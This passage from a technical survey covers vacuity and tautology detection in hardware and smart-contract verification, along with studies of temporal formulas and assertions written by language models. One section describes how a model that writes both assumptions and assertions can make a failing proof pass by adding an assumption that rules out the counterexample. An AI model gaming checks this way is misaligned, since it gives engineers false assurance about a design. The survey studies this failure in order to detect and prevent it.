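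Bustan and colleagues show that a tool can decide regular vacuity with memory exponential in the length of the property (EXPSPACE), whereas model checking in the same logic needs only polynomial memory (PSPACE). They also prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, which suggests that the extra computation is unavoidable in general. It arises when the same sequence occurs both as a trigger ("whenever this happens, …") and as a requirement ("this must happen"). This was rare in the industrial examples they examined. One case was a clock pattern that has to occur once and then follow each of its own occurrences. A sequence that occurs only as a trigger, as in both assertions above, needs no quantifier. The tool replaces it with a sequence that matches any interval and runs one ordinary check.

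They also propose two weaker definitions that stay in PSPACE even for shared sequences. One allows only intervals of the same length as the original, and the other replaces the individual conditions inside the sequence. Both flag more passes than the general definition does. Suppose a signal is low for the first three ticks after reset and high ever after, and a property requires it to be high once a, b and c have occurred in those three ticks. Both weaker definitions flag this pass, because only the length of the sequence affects the result. The general definition does not, because a shorter interval would break the property.

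| Definition | What can replace the part | Cost of checking a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | any formula of the logic | one model-checking run if the part has one polarity; no known algorithm in 2003 for mixed polarity in LTL |
| Structure | any set of the design's states | co-NP-complete in the size of the design |
| Trace | any pattern of true and false along an execution | same as LTL model checking |
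| Bisimulation | any set of states, in every bisimilar design | EXPTIME-complete for CTL, 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL\*; same as model checking for parts under "all branches" only |
| Regular | any set of intervals | in EXPSPACE and NEXPTIME-hard; PSPACE if each sequence has one polarity |

### A consequent that is always true

A specification may contain a sentence such as "while valid is high, p may be high or low". This gives permission and requires nothing, but a language model that has to produce an assertion for every sentence could well turn it into

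G(valid → (p ∨ ¬p)).

Neither Armoni and colleagues nor Gurfinkel and Chechik discuss this exact property, but we can work out what their definitions imply for it in a few lines. Assume a design in which valid is sometimes high with p and sometimes high without it.

| Part replaced | Replacement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| first p | false | G(valid → ¬p) | fails |
| second p | true | G(valid → p) | fails |
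| p ∨ ¬p | false | G ¬valid | fails |
| valid | true | G(p ∨ ¬p) | holds |
| both p's | x | G(valid → (x ∨ ¬x)) | holds |

The third row is the antecedent check that commercial tools run by default, and it finds no problem because valid is reachable. Testing the two occurrences of p separately finds no problem either. A tool that stopped there would report the pass as non-vacuous, although no design could violate the assertion.

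Replacing both occurrences of p together exposes the vacuity. Gurfinkel and Chechik prove more generally that if part of a property is true whatever happens, and p occurs only in that part, then the property is vacuous in p on every design.

The single-occurrence test also catches this assertion if it covers the antecedent, as the fourth row shows. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* calls for testing all subformulas, so a tool that follows it would raise an alert. But the alert would show only that valid makes no difference. An engineer would get the same alert about a sound assertion on a design that always guarantees the consequent. The joint replacement gives a better diagnosis because it shows that the assertion does not constrain p, the signal it is supposed to be about.

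Small variations defeat one test or the other. The assertion `req1 && req2 |-> req2 && req1` is equally empty, but on the original arbiter, replacing any single occurrence makes it fail, so only the joint replacement detects the vacuity. Now suppose the design has two signals, `full` and `not_full`, that always have opposite values. In `G(valid → (full ∨ not_full))`, no signal occurs twice, and replacing either `full` or `not_full` with `x` breaks the property. Only replacing `valid` reveals that the consequent always holds.

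### Harmless passes

More thorough tests also raise more alerts, and some alerts need no repair. The arbiter provides three kinds of example.

If the product has only one client, the request line for client 2 is tied off on purpose, and the arbiter property for that client will become useful again in the two-client version.

An engineer may also write a defensive assertion such as

```
gnt1 && gnt2 |=> !gnt1 && !gnt2
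```

so that if a double grant ever occurs, both grants drop at the next tick. The antecedent is unreachable on a correct arbiter. The strengthened property in the vacuity test is in fact the ban on double grants, which the engineer wants to hold.

Finally, a design may do more than the property requires. An arbiter that gives the two clients alternate ticks, whether or not they request them, satisfies AG(req2 → AF gnt2). It also satisfies AG AF gnt2, so req2 is irrelevant and the pass is vacuous, although nothing is wrong with the arbiter. Bustan and colleagues' test gives the same kind of alert for the design that keeps `ack` high all the time, which they treat as an error. Only someone who knows what the design is for can tell the two cases apart.

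Wider definitions would add to these alerts. In *Parameterized Vacuity*, Samer and Veith (2004) argue that the usual definition covers only extreme cases. Gurfinkel and Chechik describe Samer and Veith's notion as also allowing a stronger formula, such as AX p, to replace a weaker one, such as AF p. On the arbiter where client 2 has priority, this would flag "eventually granted". The engineer may have overlooked how fast the grant comes, or may have deliberately left room for a slower later version.

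Experience at Intel was similarly mixed. Armoni and colleagues report that vacuity checks helped mostly when engineers had removed something important while cutting parts out of a design, or adding assumptions, to make the proof feasible. In one design, a wrong assumption about the environment had fixed a signal at false. Other alerts pointed to redundant parts of the specification. They leave users to decide which alerts to ignore.

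This fits poorly with IBM's statement that vacuous passes always point to a real problem. Later papers make weaker claims. Purandare and Somenzi write that such properties "often signal problems", and *Timed vacuity*, a paper on real-time systems, uses the phrase "typically reveal problems". The difference may come partly from the tests, since the redundant conditions that IBM's single replacement tends to miss are more often harmless.

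Ben-David and colleagues drew the practical conclusion and narrowed the definition. They describe an engineer who may wait a long time for vacuity results that do not interest her. Their alternative, temporal antecedent failure, extends antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over several ticks. Consider this assertion on the original arbiter:

```
req1 ##1 gnt2 |=> !gnt2
```

Client 1 makes requests and client 2 receives grants, but a grant to client 2 never comes one tick after a request from client 1, so the antecedent never completes. To check such a property, a model checker builds an automaton, a small state machine that tracks how much of the sequence has occurred. In this example, the automaton never gets past "req1 seen". Ben-David and colleagues use the automaton for the original property to determine whether a pass is vacuous and explain why. In their experiments, this added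 negligibly to the total running time.

They report that, in their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. That is more believable than the same claim about every vacuous pass, but the tied-off client and the defensive assertion are both antecedent failures, so "always" is right only if a property that cannot apply to the present design counts as a problem in itself. The narrower definition also misses some real problems, such as G(valid → (p ∨ ¬p)), which it does not flag because valid is reachable.

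Shoham Ben-David and Orna Kupferman proposed keeping the wider test and ranking its alerts by how likely the strengthened property is to hold on a random execution, where each signal is high or low by chance at every tick. For the arbiter property, one strengthened version is G ¬req2. Its probability is 0 on an endless random execution, because client 2 is certain to make a request at some point. If a design satisfies G ¬req2, something has prevented the requests, so that alert comes first. Another version is GF gnt2, which requires grants to keep coming. Its probability is 1, so an alert based on it, as on the arbiter with alternating ticks, comes last.

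This ordering matches most engineers' intuition for the arbiter property, but it does not separate faults from harmless passes in general. The defensive assertion leads to G ¬(gnt1 ∧ gnt2), which has probability 0, so a harmless pass would rank first. For G(valid → (p ∨ ¬p)), both replacements that expose the vacuity give formulas that are true on every execution and so have probability 1. A ranking based on probability alone would put this assertion last, even though it can never fail.

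## Contradictory assumptions and properties that no design could violate

An engineer cannot tell from a vacuity alert alone what to repair. The design may never do what the property describes, the assumptions may forbid it, or no design could violate the property. Rerunning the tool without the assumptions, as Siemens advises, shows whether they are the cause. If they are not, a further check is needed to tell whether the problem is in the design or the property.

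### Telling the causes apart

Take the arbiter assertion `req2 |=> s_eventually gnt2` again. On the chip with client 2's request line tied to zero, the design itself rules out the antecedent. Now suppose both clients are connected, but the verification setup still contains this line:

```
assume property (@(posedge clk) !req2);
```

The assumption forbids requests that the design allows, so the assertion passes vacuously even though this is the original arbiter, which starves client 2. Someone may have added the assumption to simplify an earlier proof about client 1.

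The fault can also lie in the property. In `req2 && !req2 |=> gnt2` the antecedent contradicts itself. In `req1 && req2 |-> req2 && req1` the consequent repeats the antecedent. Every design satisfies both. Three checks separate the cases:

| Situation | Antecedent reachable with the assumptions | Antecedent reachable without them | Some pattern of signals violates the property |
|---|---|---|---|
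| Request line tied to zero | no | no | yes |
| Leftover assumption | no | yes | yes |
| Antecedent contradicts itself | no | no | no |
| Consequent repeats the antecedent | yes | yes | no |

The two reachability checks are `cover` runs on the antecedent. In the system that Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues built, JasperGold runs the first check for every assertion to identify vacuous proofs. The last column is a validity check. The tool ignores the design, lets every signal take any value at any tick, and searches for an execution that violates the property. If none exists, the property is valid, or a tautology, and proving it gives no information about the design. A tool needs this check as well because both `cover` runs can succeed on such a property, as they do in the last row.

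When an assumption causes the problem, engineers on a large project may have to find it among hundreds. Siemens recommends a divide-and-conquer method by Anshul Jain of Oski Technology. The method switches groups of assumptions on and off, and needs at most 15 runs to find a single faulty assumption among 1,000.

A solver can sometimes identify the contradictory parts directly. Schuppan (2012), in *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution*, treats verification as a satisfiability question. If an LTL formula can describe the system, the system satisfies a property exactly when the description and the property's negation cannot both hold. An unsatisfiable core is a part of this combined formula that is contradictory on its own. On the tied-off chip, a violation would need a request that never receives a grant. The description "client 2 never requests" already contradicts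 "client 2 requests at some point", so a core can leave out the grant. Schuppan uses this to extend the method to vacuity.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

Several assumptions together can forbid all behaviour, not just one kind as the leftover assumption does. Suppose one engineer keeps the arbiter busy by assuming that at least one client is requesting at every tick, and another assumes that both request lines are low in the first tick after reset. No input satisfies both assumptions at that tick, so the checker has no legal executions to examine. It will prove that double grants never happen, and also that they happen at every tick. A satisfiability check on all the assumptions together finds the contradiction. Asserting the constant false also finds it, because that assertion can pass only if there are no legal executions.

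Some contradictions appear only after a particular event. These two assumptions describe client 1:

```
assume property (@(posedge clk) gnt1 |-> req1);
assume property (@(posedge clk) req1 |=> !req1);
```

The first assumption means that the client keeps requesting while it holds the grant, and the second means that a request lasts one tick. Each is a plausible rule for a client, and they are satisfiable together, because both hold if client 1 never makes a request. But if it does make one, the arbiter grants it at the next tick, when the first assumption requires `req1` to be high and the second requires it to be low, so no legal execution can continue.

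An assertion normally has to hold only as long as the assumptions have held. The false assertion `req1 |=> !gnt1` therefore passes, because it would fail at the tick that the assumptions rule out. A `cover` run on `req1` does not detect the problem, because the trace up to the request is legal. The replacement test does, because the assertion still passes with false as its consequent, which shows that no legal tick follows a request.

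*FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a protocol for checking AI-generated designs and code against the request behind them, has a separate check for this fault. An assumption may restrict the environment but not the design, so every reachable state should have at least one legal input other than a reset. The check searches for a blocking state, which is a reachable state with no such input. In the example, this is the state one tick after client 1's first request. The search is harder than an ordinary reachability run because the tool must find a state and also show that every input other than a reset is illegal there.

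### Vacuity before any design exists

A property that some designs violate can still contain a part that does not affect its meaning. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (2008), Dana Fisman, Orna Kupferman, Sarai Sheinvald-Faragy and Moshe Vardi called a property inherently vacuous if every design that satisfies it does so vacuously. They proved that this happens exactly when the property is equivalent to one of its mutations, meaning a version with some part replaced.

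For example, consider

G(req2 → (gnt2 ∨ F gnt2)).

F includes the present moment, so the first gnt2 is redundant. Replacing it with false gives G(req2 → F gnt2), which is the same property. The author may have meant gnt2 ∨ X gnt2, which sets a much tighter deadline by requiring a grant now or at the next tick. The formula is not a tautology, since the starving arbiter violates it, but any arbiter that satisfies it does so vacuously because the first gnt2 doesn't affect the result.

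The test needs only the formula, so an engineer can run it as soon as the requirement has been formalised, before design work starts. Call the original formula φ and the version with the replacement φ′. φ′ implies φ by the polarity argument behind the replacement test, so the solver only has to check whether φ implies φ′. It looks for an execution that satisfies φ and violates φ′. If it finds none, the two formulas are equivalent and φ is inherently vacuous.

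*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) applies this kind of test to requirements that involve real time and measured quantities, for systems such as cars and medical devices. It uses metric interval temporal logic, which gives each temporal operator a time window. F[0,30] p means that p holds at some point in the next 30 seconds, and G[0,20] p means that p holds throughout the next 20 seconds.

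In one of their tasks, the vehicle's speed v has to go over 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and stay there for 20 seconds. A user with a background in formal logic wrote

F[0,30]( v > 100 → G[0,20]( v > 100 ) ).

No car can violate this. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment. If the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, the implication is true at the start. Writing "and" instead of the arrow gives the intended requirement.

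Their debugging tool first separates overlapping conditions. For example, a speed above 100 is also above 80, and a solver that treated the two conditions as unrelated signals would miss faults that depend on the connection. The tool therefore splits "above 80" into "above 100" and "above 80 but not above 100". It then checks whether a requirement is unsatisfiable or a tautology. After that, it looks for redundant conjuncts, which follow from the rest of the formula, and finally for inherent vacuity.

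They ran the checks on 87 formulas from a user study in which thirty people used a graphical editor to formalise ten automotive requirements. Twenty were members of Arizona State University with little or no experience of requirements, and ten were from industry and had worked with requirements.

| Check | Formulas tested | Formulas flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable or tautological | 87 | 5 |
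| Redundant conjunct | 82 | 9 |
| Inherently vacuous | 73 | 5 |

In total, the tool flagged 19 of the 87 formulas (22%) without using any model of a car. The other 68 may still be wrong, because a formula can pass all three checks and misstate the English.

The alerts also need interpretation. One task required that, at every point in the first 40 seconds, the speed go over 100 within the next 10 seconds. A user wrote two conjuncts, G[0,40] fast and G[0,40] F[0,10] fast, where "fast" means a speed above 100. The tool reported the second as redundant, because a car that is always fast is also fast at some point in every 10 seconds. But the second conjunct is the actual requirement, so a user who deleted it as redundant would have kept only the mistaken one. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) recommends removing model-written assertions that a stronger assertion implies,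 to save proof time. That carries the same risk if the stronger assertion is a mistranslation.

The tool took seven seconds to find the tautology above, but 11 hours on one formula with four conditions. For some formulas, it can drop the time windows and solve the plain LTL version instead, which was 36 to 333 times faster on eight examples.

### Vacuous test runs

Checks on a formula alone can't show whether a test ever triggers it. G[0,5](req → F[0,10] ack) passes all three checks above, but a recorded run with no request in its first five seconds satisfies it without testing whether requests are acknowledged. Dokhanchi and colleagues call such a run a vacuous signal.

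To detect one, the tool computes the window in which the antecedent can affect the result and checks whether the antecedent stayed false throughout it. For nested operators, the tool adds the bounds of their windows. If G[1,2] encloses G[4,6](c → F[0,2] d), for example, c can affect the result only between seconds 5 and 8. The check's running time is proportional to the length of the recording and the size of the formula.

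They tried it on a simulated automatic transmission, with a tool called S-TaLiRo generating inputs in search of violations:

| Antecedent | Runs in which it never held |
|---|---|
| Shift from second gear to first | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| Shift into first gear | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| Engine speed at most 4,500 for the whole run | 97 of 307 |
| Vehicle speed at least 80 within 10 seconds | 1,996 of 2,000 |

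For three of the four requirements, more than 99% of the runs never triggered the antecedent. This is weak vacuity in Ball and Kupferman's sense, because the percentages measure the test inputs, not the requirements.

The last requirement has another fault, which the count does not show. In the English version, the vehicle must go over 80 within 10 seconds *and* keep its engine speed under 4,500 from then on. The formula instead puts an implication inside "eventually", the same mistake that produced the tautology about speeds over 100. Any run in which the vehicle starts below 80 therefore satisfies the formula at time zero. If the simulations start that way, even the four runs that reached 80 could not have violated it.

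*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) measures vacuity for a whole policy, the strategy a system learns by trial and error in reinforcement learning, when temporal formulas guide the training. For example, a robot that never picks up a parcel vacuously satisfies every rule about how to deliver one.

### Certora's sanity checks

Software verifiers need similar safeguards. The Certora Prover checks smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Its users write rules in which `require` states an assumption and `assert` states what must follow. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* gives this example:

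```
rule vacuous {
    uint x;
    require x > 2;
    require x < 1;
    assert f(x) == 2;
}
```

No number is both above 2 and below 1, so the rule passes whatever the function f does. The prover's vacuity check leaves out the assertions and tests whether any execution reaches the end of the rule, and in this case none does.

The end of a rule can also be unreachable even when its `require` statements are compatible. In another of Certora's examples, a rule deposits money into a contract, transfers it to a recipient, and asserts that the recipient's balance is positive. Both calls use the same transaction settings, including the amount of currency attached. `deposit` always fails if that amount is zero, and `transfer` always fails if it is nonzero. No execution completes both calls, so the assertion is never tested. A satisfiability check on the `require` statements alone would miss this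 because the contradiction is in the contract's code.

The tautology check drops all `require` and `if` conditions and tests whether an assertion still always holds. It flags `x < 2 || x >= 2`, which every number satisfies. The check also uses the contract's code, so it would flag `square(x) >= 0` if `square` is a contract function that squares its input. That assertion is not strictly valid, since a faulty version of `square` could violate it, and an engineer might want to keep it to guard against later changes.

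The trivial-invariant check flags an invariant about the contract's state, such as `x * x >= 0`, if it holds in every conceivable state and not only in the reachable ones. Certora suggests rewriting such an invariant as an ordinary rule, which is faster to verify.

Two other checks detect unnecessary parts of a specification. For an assertion "p implies q", the prover reports if p is always false or always true, or if q is always true. If x is an unsigned integer, `(x < 0) => (x >= 5)` passes because x is never negative, and `(x < 5) => (x >= 0)` passes for the same reason. The prover can also flag a redundant assumption, such as `require x > 2` after `require x > 3`.

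All of these checks are off by default. The basic mode runs the vacuity and trivial-invariant checks, and the advanced mode runs all the checks. Certora recommends starting with the basic mode because the advanced mode flags some correct rules. Wider definitions of vacuity have led to a similar problem in hardware verification.

### Temporal properties translated from English

Language models can easily produce many temporal formulas from English requirements, but few studies measure how often these formulas are contradictory or trivially true. Studies usually score a translation by whether it is equivalent to a reference formula, which doesn't distinguish tautologies from other wrong answers. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports that GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly. *LTLGuard* (2026) tests four small open models and scores valid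 syntax and equivalence. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) keeps contradictory and trivial formulas out of its 1,475 references, but also scores the models' translations by equivalence.

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, do report rates. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on requirements from 13 fields, such as aerospace and medical devices. The model rewrites each requirement in structured English, which a fixed program converts to LTL. The temporal logic library Spot then checks whether the formula is unsatisfiable or a tautology, and a repair step tries to fix formulas that fail.

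After repair, 93.7% of the outputs were well-formed. Of those, 3.2% were contradictory, and 4.6% of the satisfiable ones were tautologies, or about 3% and 4% of all outputs. The paper's error breakdown implies about 9% and 5% instead, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both sets of figures are for a model rewarded during training for passing these same checks. Without those rewards, 8.8% of the well-formed outputs were contradictory and 10.2% of the satisfiable ones were tautologies. Quansah and Bonnah report only syntax and equivalence for the 2024 general-purpose models in the comparison, so the rates for an ordinary chatbot remain unknown.

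Passing the checks was weak evidence that a translation was right. About 86% of outputs passed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference, so roughly two thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong. In a manual sample of 100 such errors, the most common was a misplaced scope. For example, the model might write (p U q) → r where the reference has p U (q → r), with "p U q" meaning "p holds until q does". Both formulas are satisfiable and neither is a tautology. The checks also test only the whole formula, so they would accept G(req2 → (gnt2 ∨ F gnt2)), which is inherently vacuous.

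Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested more recent models but judged the results by hand. Six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each translated 15 requirements five times, and about three quarters of the 450 formulas were correct. They counted 23 errors in which the formula could be true while the requirement was violated.

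One of those requirements allows a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that automatic mode selection is active and p that the override is permitted. When e or h holds, the antecedent is false and the formula is satisfied whether or not the override is permitted. The formula therefore never prohibits anything, which was the point of the exception. Only 17% of the translations of this requirement were correct. But the formula is not vacuous in general. In a system where automatic selection is sometimes active outside the special conditions, its antecedent is reachable and its consequent can fail. A vacuity test could pass it, and someone would still have to notice that half of the requirement is missing.

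### When one model writes both the assumptions and the assertions

The risk grows when a model can also write assumptions, because contradictory assumptions make every assertion pass. A model can cause this by accident, for example by turning two incompatible sentences about the environment into two `assume` statements. If the workflow counts proven assertions as success, or returns each counterexample to the model for correction, the model can also easily make a failure disappear by adding an assumption.

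Outright contradictions are the easier problem, because the checks described above find them. A plausible assumption can do as much damage. Suppose a model receives the trace in which the original arbiter starves client 2 while both clients keep requesting. It responds with

```
assume property (@(posedge clk) !(req1 && req2));
```

The assertion about client 2 now passes, because without competition client 2 gets its grant at the next tick. The assumption is satisfiable and has no blocking state. Requests from client 2 still occur, so the pass is not vacuous. But the assumption rules out competing requests, the only situation in which an arbiter has to choose. Deleting the assumption makes the assertion fail again, but this is weak evidence of a problem, since deleting any assumption that a proof needs has the same effect.

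Shashank reports a case from tests in which language models wrote both assumptions and properties for four hardware designs. One design was a FIFO, a buffer that releases data in the order in which it arrived. Its usage rules forbade the producer from pushing data while the buffer was full, and one model adopted this rule as an assumption. A producer can always refrain from pushing, so the blocking-state check did not flag the assumption. But the assumption excluded every execution that could show how the buffer handles a push when full. The vacuity check found that two of the model's properties could no longer be triggered.

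To catch what vacuity checks miss, FCP has a second model formalise the same requirements independently and compares the results. The comparison must keep each property with its own assumptions. An earlier version of FCP pooled both models' assumptions, so the FIFO assumption also restricted the second model's properties and hid the disagreement. That version wrongly certified four requirements that a faulty FIFO violated. Comparing each property under its own assumptions eliminated the four errors and showed that the first model's version of every requirement was weaker than the second's.

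The comparison requires a lot of human review. On the correct reference designs, FCP accepted only 31 of 104 model-written formalisations without review. The comparison also depends on the two models making different mistakes, but for the arbiter in the study, both misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

An engineer can test an assumption about a neighbouring block more directly, by turning it into an assertion and checking it on that block. In one of Shashank's designs, a hub where a selector feeds a bridge, the selector broke the rules that the bridge assumes its inputs follow. Proofs about the complete hub had not revealed this, because the bridge in use reads its inputs only when it is idle.

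## What hardware assertions written by language models prove and miss

Studies of model-written hardware assertions usually count how many compile and how many a formal tool proves. In *HierSVA*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also counted vacuous passes for twelve models and measured how much of each design the remaining proofs check. None of the six earlier benchmarks in their comparison reports a vacuity rate.

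### The vacuous share for twelve models

The designs come from BaseJump STL, an open-source library of hardware building blocks such as buffers, caches and network components. Several fabricated chips contain parts of it. The benchmark uses 342 of its modules. Of these, 150 contain no other modules, and the rest contain modules nested up to nine levels deep. A model receives the source code of one module and assertions already proven about the modules inside it, and returns a complete file of assertions in a single answer. VC Formal, a commercial checker from Synopsys, then tries to prove each assertion.

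VC Formal labels a pass vacuous if the assertion is an implication (`|->` or `|=>`) whose antecedent cannot hold on any reachable trace. Commercial tools run this narrow check by default, and Nie and colleagues note that the theory of vacuity covers more cases.

| Model | Modules where the output compiled | Assertions proven non-vacuously | Assertions that passed vacuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 73.4% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
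| Kimi K2.6 | 64.4% | 86.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.4% | 86.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.9% | 76.8% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.6% | 84.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 76.9% | 91.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 73.4% | 76.9% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 90.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.0% | 77.9% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.1% | 74.0% | 6.5% |
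| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.8% | 58.2% | 15.4% |
| Mean | 67.1% | 82.1% | 2.7% |

MiniMax M2.7, whose output compiled for fewer than one module in five, raises the mean to 2.7%. The other eleven models average about 1.5%.

The vacuous passes also cluster in certain kinds of module. Claude Opus 4.7's vacuous pass rate is 1.8% overall but 14.3% on the library's "async" modules, which pass signals between clocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on the same group is 11.8%. About a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's assertions passed vacuously on modules with three or four levels of hierarchy below them. An engineer who works on one part of a chip could therefore see a much higher rate than the average.

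The test conditions probably kept the rates down. The prompt lists vacuous antecedents first among common mistakes, recommends antecedents that occur in normal operation, and warns that trivially true assertions will lower the model's score. The model can also read the source code to see which signals exist and when they change. A model given only an English specification lacks this information. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* warns that such a model may invent a signal, and that an assertion with this signal in its antecedent may then pass vacuously within a few cycles. A tool may instead reject the assertion because it cannot find the signal in the design.

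### Why 2.7% is not comparable with IBM's 20%

IBM's engineers reported that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. This figure does not show that language models now write better properties than engineers did in the 1990s.

The designs were at different stages. On a new design, an antecedent is often unreachable because the design is faulty or the input constraints were written hastily. BaseJump STL already works in silicon, so few such faults can remain. The models in HierSVA also described finished code they were given, whereas an engineer on a first run describes what a design should do.

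The two figures also count different things. VC Formal flags only implications as vacuous, so on the chip with client 2's request line tied to zero, it would count the ban on double grants as an ordinary proof. IBM's method could flag properties of other forms too. Nie and colleagues also divide the number of vacuous passes by all the assertions in the files that compiled, including assertions that failed. Dividing by the passes alone raises the mean to about 3.2% and MiniMax M2.7's rate to about 21%. We can't recalculate IBM's 20% on the same basis without the counts behind it. A fair comparison would need engineers and models to write assertions for the same new designs and run them through the same tool.

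### Changing the design instead of the property

A vacuity rate near zero shows that the situations described in the assertions occur, but not how much of the design's behaviour the assertions constrain. Engineers measure that with a test that works in the opposite direction.

Most vacuity algorithms check the effect of mutating the specification, as Ben-David and Kupferman write in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*. Mutation testing changes the design instead. A tool puts one small fault into the design's source code, for example by swapping an operator or fixing a signal at zero, and checks the same assertions again. An assertion detects the fault if it passed on the original design but fails on the faulty one. Mutation coverage is the share of faults that at least one assertion detects.

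In the notation used earlier, a vacuity test checks whether M ⊨ φ[ψ ← false] for a positive part ψ, and a mutation test checks whether M′ ⊨ φ, where M′ is the faulty design. A pass indicates a problem in both cases. It means that ψ has no effect on the result in the vacuity test, and that φ does not detect the fault in the mutation test.

The two tests can disagree on the original arbiter, in which client 1 has priority. The arbiter sets the next value of gnt1 to req1 and the next value of gnt2 to "req2 and not req1". One possible fault is omitting the "not req1", which lets both clients hold the grant at once. Two others are gnt1 stuck at zero and gnt2 stuck at zero.

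| Assertion | Antecedent reachable on the correct arbiter | "not req1" missing | gnt1 stuck at 0 | gnt2 stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `req1 \|=> gnt1` | yes | missed | detected | missed |
| `!(gnt1 && gnt2)` | no antecedent | detected | missed | missed |
| `req2 && !req1 \|=> gnt2` | yes | missed | missed | detected |
| `gnt1 && req2 \|-> req2 && gnt1` | yes | missed | missed | missed |
| `gnt1 && gnt2 \|=> !gnt1 && !gnt2` | no | detected | missed | missed |

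The first three assertions each detect only one fault, but together they detect all three. The fourth is a tautology of the kind discussed under the rival definitions. Its antecedent is reachable, so the default vacuity check accepts it, but no fault can make it fail. The last is the defensive assertion, which passes vacuously on the correct arbiter. It still detects the missing condition, because if both clients keep requesting, the faulty arbiter gives both the grant at two consecutive ticks.

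A mutation score for the whole set of assertions would not reveal the tautology, since adding it does not change the score. *AssertCoder* (2025), a generation system, therefore also scores each assertion by the number of faults it detects and removes those that detect none. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) likewise uses mutation results to reject assertions that are vacuous or fail to distinguish faulty behaviour. A rule based only on detected faults would delete the tautology here and keep the defensive assertion, which is probably what an engineer would want.

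Proof coverage is the share of a design's logic that the prover needs to prove at least one assertion, and measuring it requires no artificial faults. The logic needed to prove an assertion is called its formal core. It is part of the assertion's cone of influence, which is all the logic that could affect the signals the assertion mentions. For the tautology about gnt1 and req2, the cone includes the line that computes gnt1, but the formal core is empty because the assertion is true whatever the value of gnt1.

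A fault outside an assertion's formal core cannot make that assertion fail, because the proof doesn't use the changed logic. A fault inside the core may also go undetected. For example, the proof that double grants never occur depends on the line that computes gnt2, but the assertion still passes when gnt2 is stuck at zero. Proof coverage therefore finds logic that the assertions don't check at all, and mutation coverage gives examples of faults they would miss. An assertion may have several proofs, so the reported core can depend on which one the prover finds.

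### How much the proofs in HierSVA cover

On average, the models' assertion sets detected 70.2% of the injected faults, and their formal cores covered 36.2% of the design's logic. Both scores could have reached 100%, because Nie and colleagues kept a module in the benchmark only if their own pipeline had produced a reference set of assertions that VC Formal fully proved, that detected every eligible fault, and whose formal core included every statement. The pipeline also used language models, but it gave them many rounds of feedback, while the models under test had one attempt.

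| Model | Assertions per module | Proven non-vacuously | Passed vacuously | Faults detected | Logic in the formal core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 44.7 | 95.2% | 0.1% | 70.4% | 37.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.9 | 86.2% | 0.2% | 89.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0 | 76.8% | 0.5% | 84.5% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.6 | 77.9% | 2.1% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

A model can lead on proof rate and vacuity rate without being especially good at detecting faults. Qwen 3.6 Max has the highest proof rate and the lowest vacuity rate of the twelve models, and it writes the most assertions, but its fault detection is only average. Kimi K2.6 wrote a quarter as many assertions per module and detected far more faults. GPT-5.5 ranks tenth in proof rate and second in fault detection. The comparison is not exact, because each model's figures cover only the modules for which its output compiled, and those sets differ.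 But the gaps are so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of them.

Nie and colleagues treat the 46-point difference between the proof rate and formal-core coverage as their main diagnostic. The size of that gap means little in itself because the proof rate is a percentage of assertions and coverage is a percentage of design logic. The difference between 70.2% and 36.2% means little for the same reason. Many faults can fall in a few statements, and after a manual audit the team also excluded faults it thought no assertion could meaningfully detect. They name this hand-made list as the benchmark's main limitation. The comparison between models is more informative because all of them faced the same exclusions.

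Formal-core coverage also falls as modules become more deeply nested. It averages 75.5% for modules that contain no other modules, about 25% at five and six levels, and 5.9% at eight levels, although only two modules are that deep. The assertions a model writes about a large module can still be proven when they cover only a small part of it.

### Assertions for a design with a known bug

Mutation coverage treats the original design as correct. A model that reads the source code can copy each line into an assertion, which almost any change to that line will then violate. For example, the assertion `req1 && req2 |=> !gnt2` copies client 2's starvation from the arbiter's code. It detects the missing "not req1", but it would also fail if an engineer deliberately gave client 2 priority to end the starvation.

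HierSVA has a separate test for this, with 28 module-bug pairs. Seven of the bugs come from the library's real history, and a language model that was not among the twelve created the other 21. Senior verification engineers reviewed all 28. The models under test received the buggy code, an English specification of the correct behaviour, and an instruction to follow the specification wherever the two disagreed. VC Formal then ran each set of assertions on both the buggy and the correct version of the module. A good set fails on the buggy version and passes on the correct one.

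Of the 336 possible combinations of model and bug, 211 produced assertions that ran on both versions:

| | At least one assertion failed | All assertions held |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 184 | 27 |
| Correct version | 122 | 89 |

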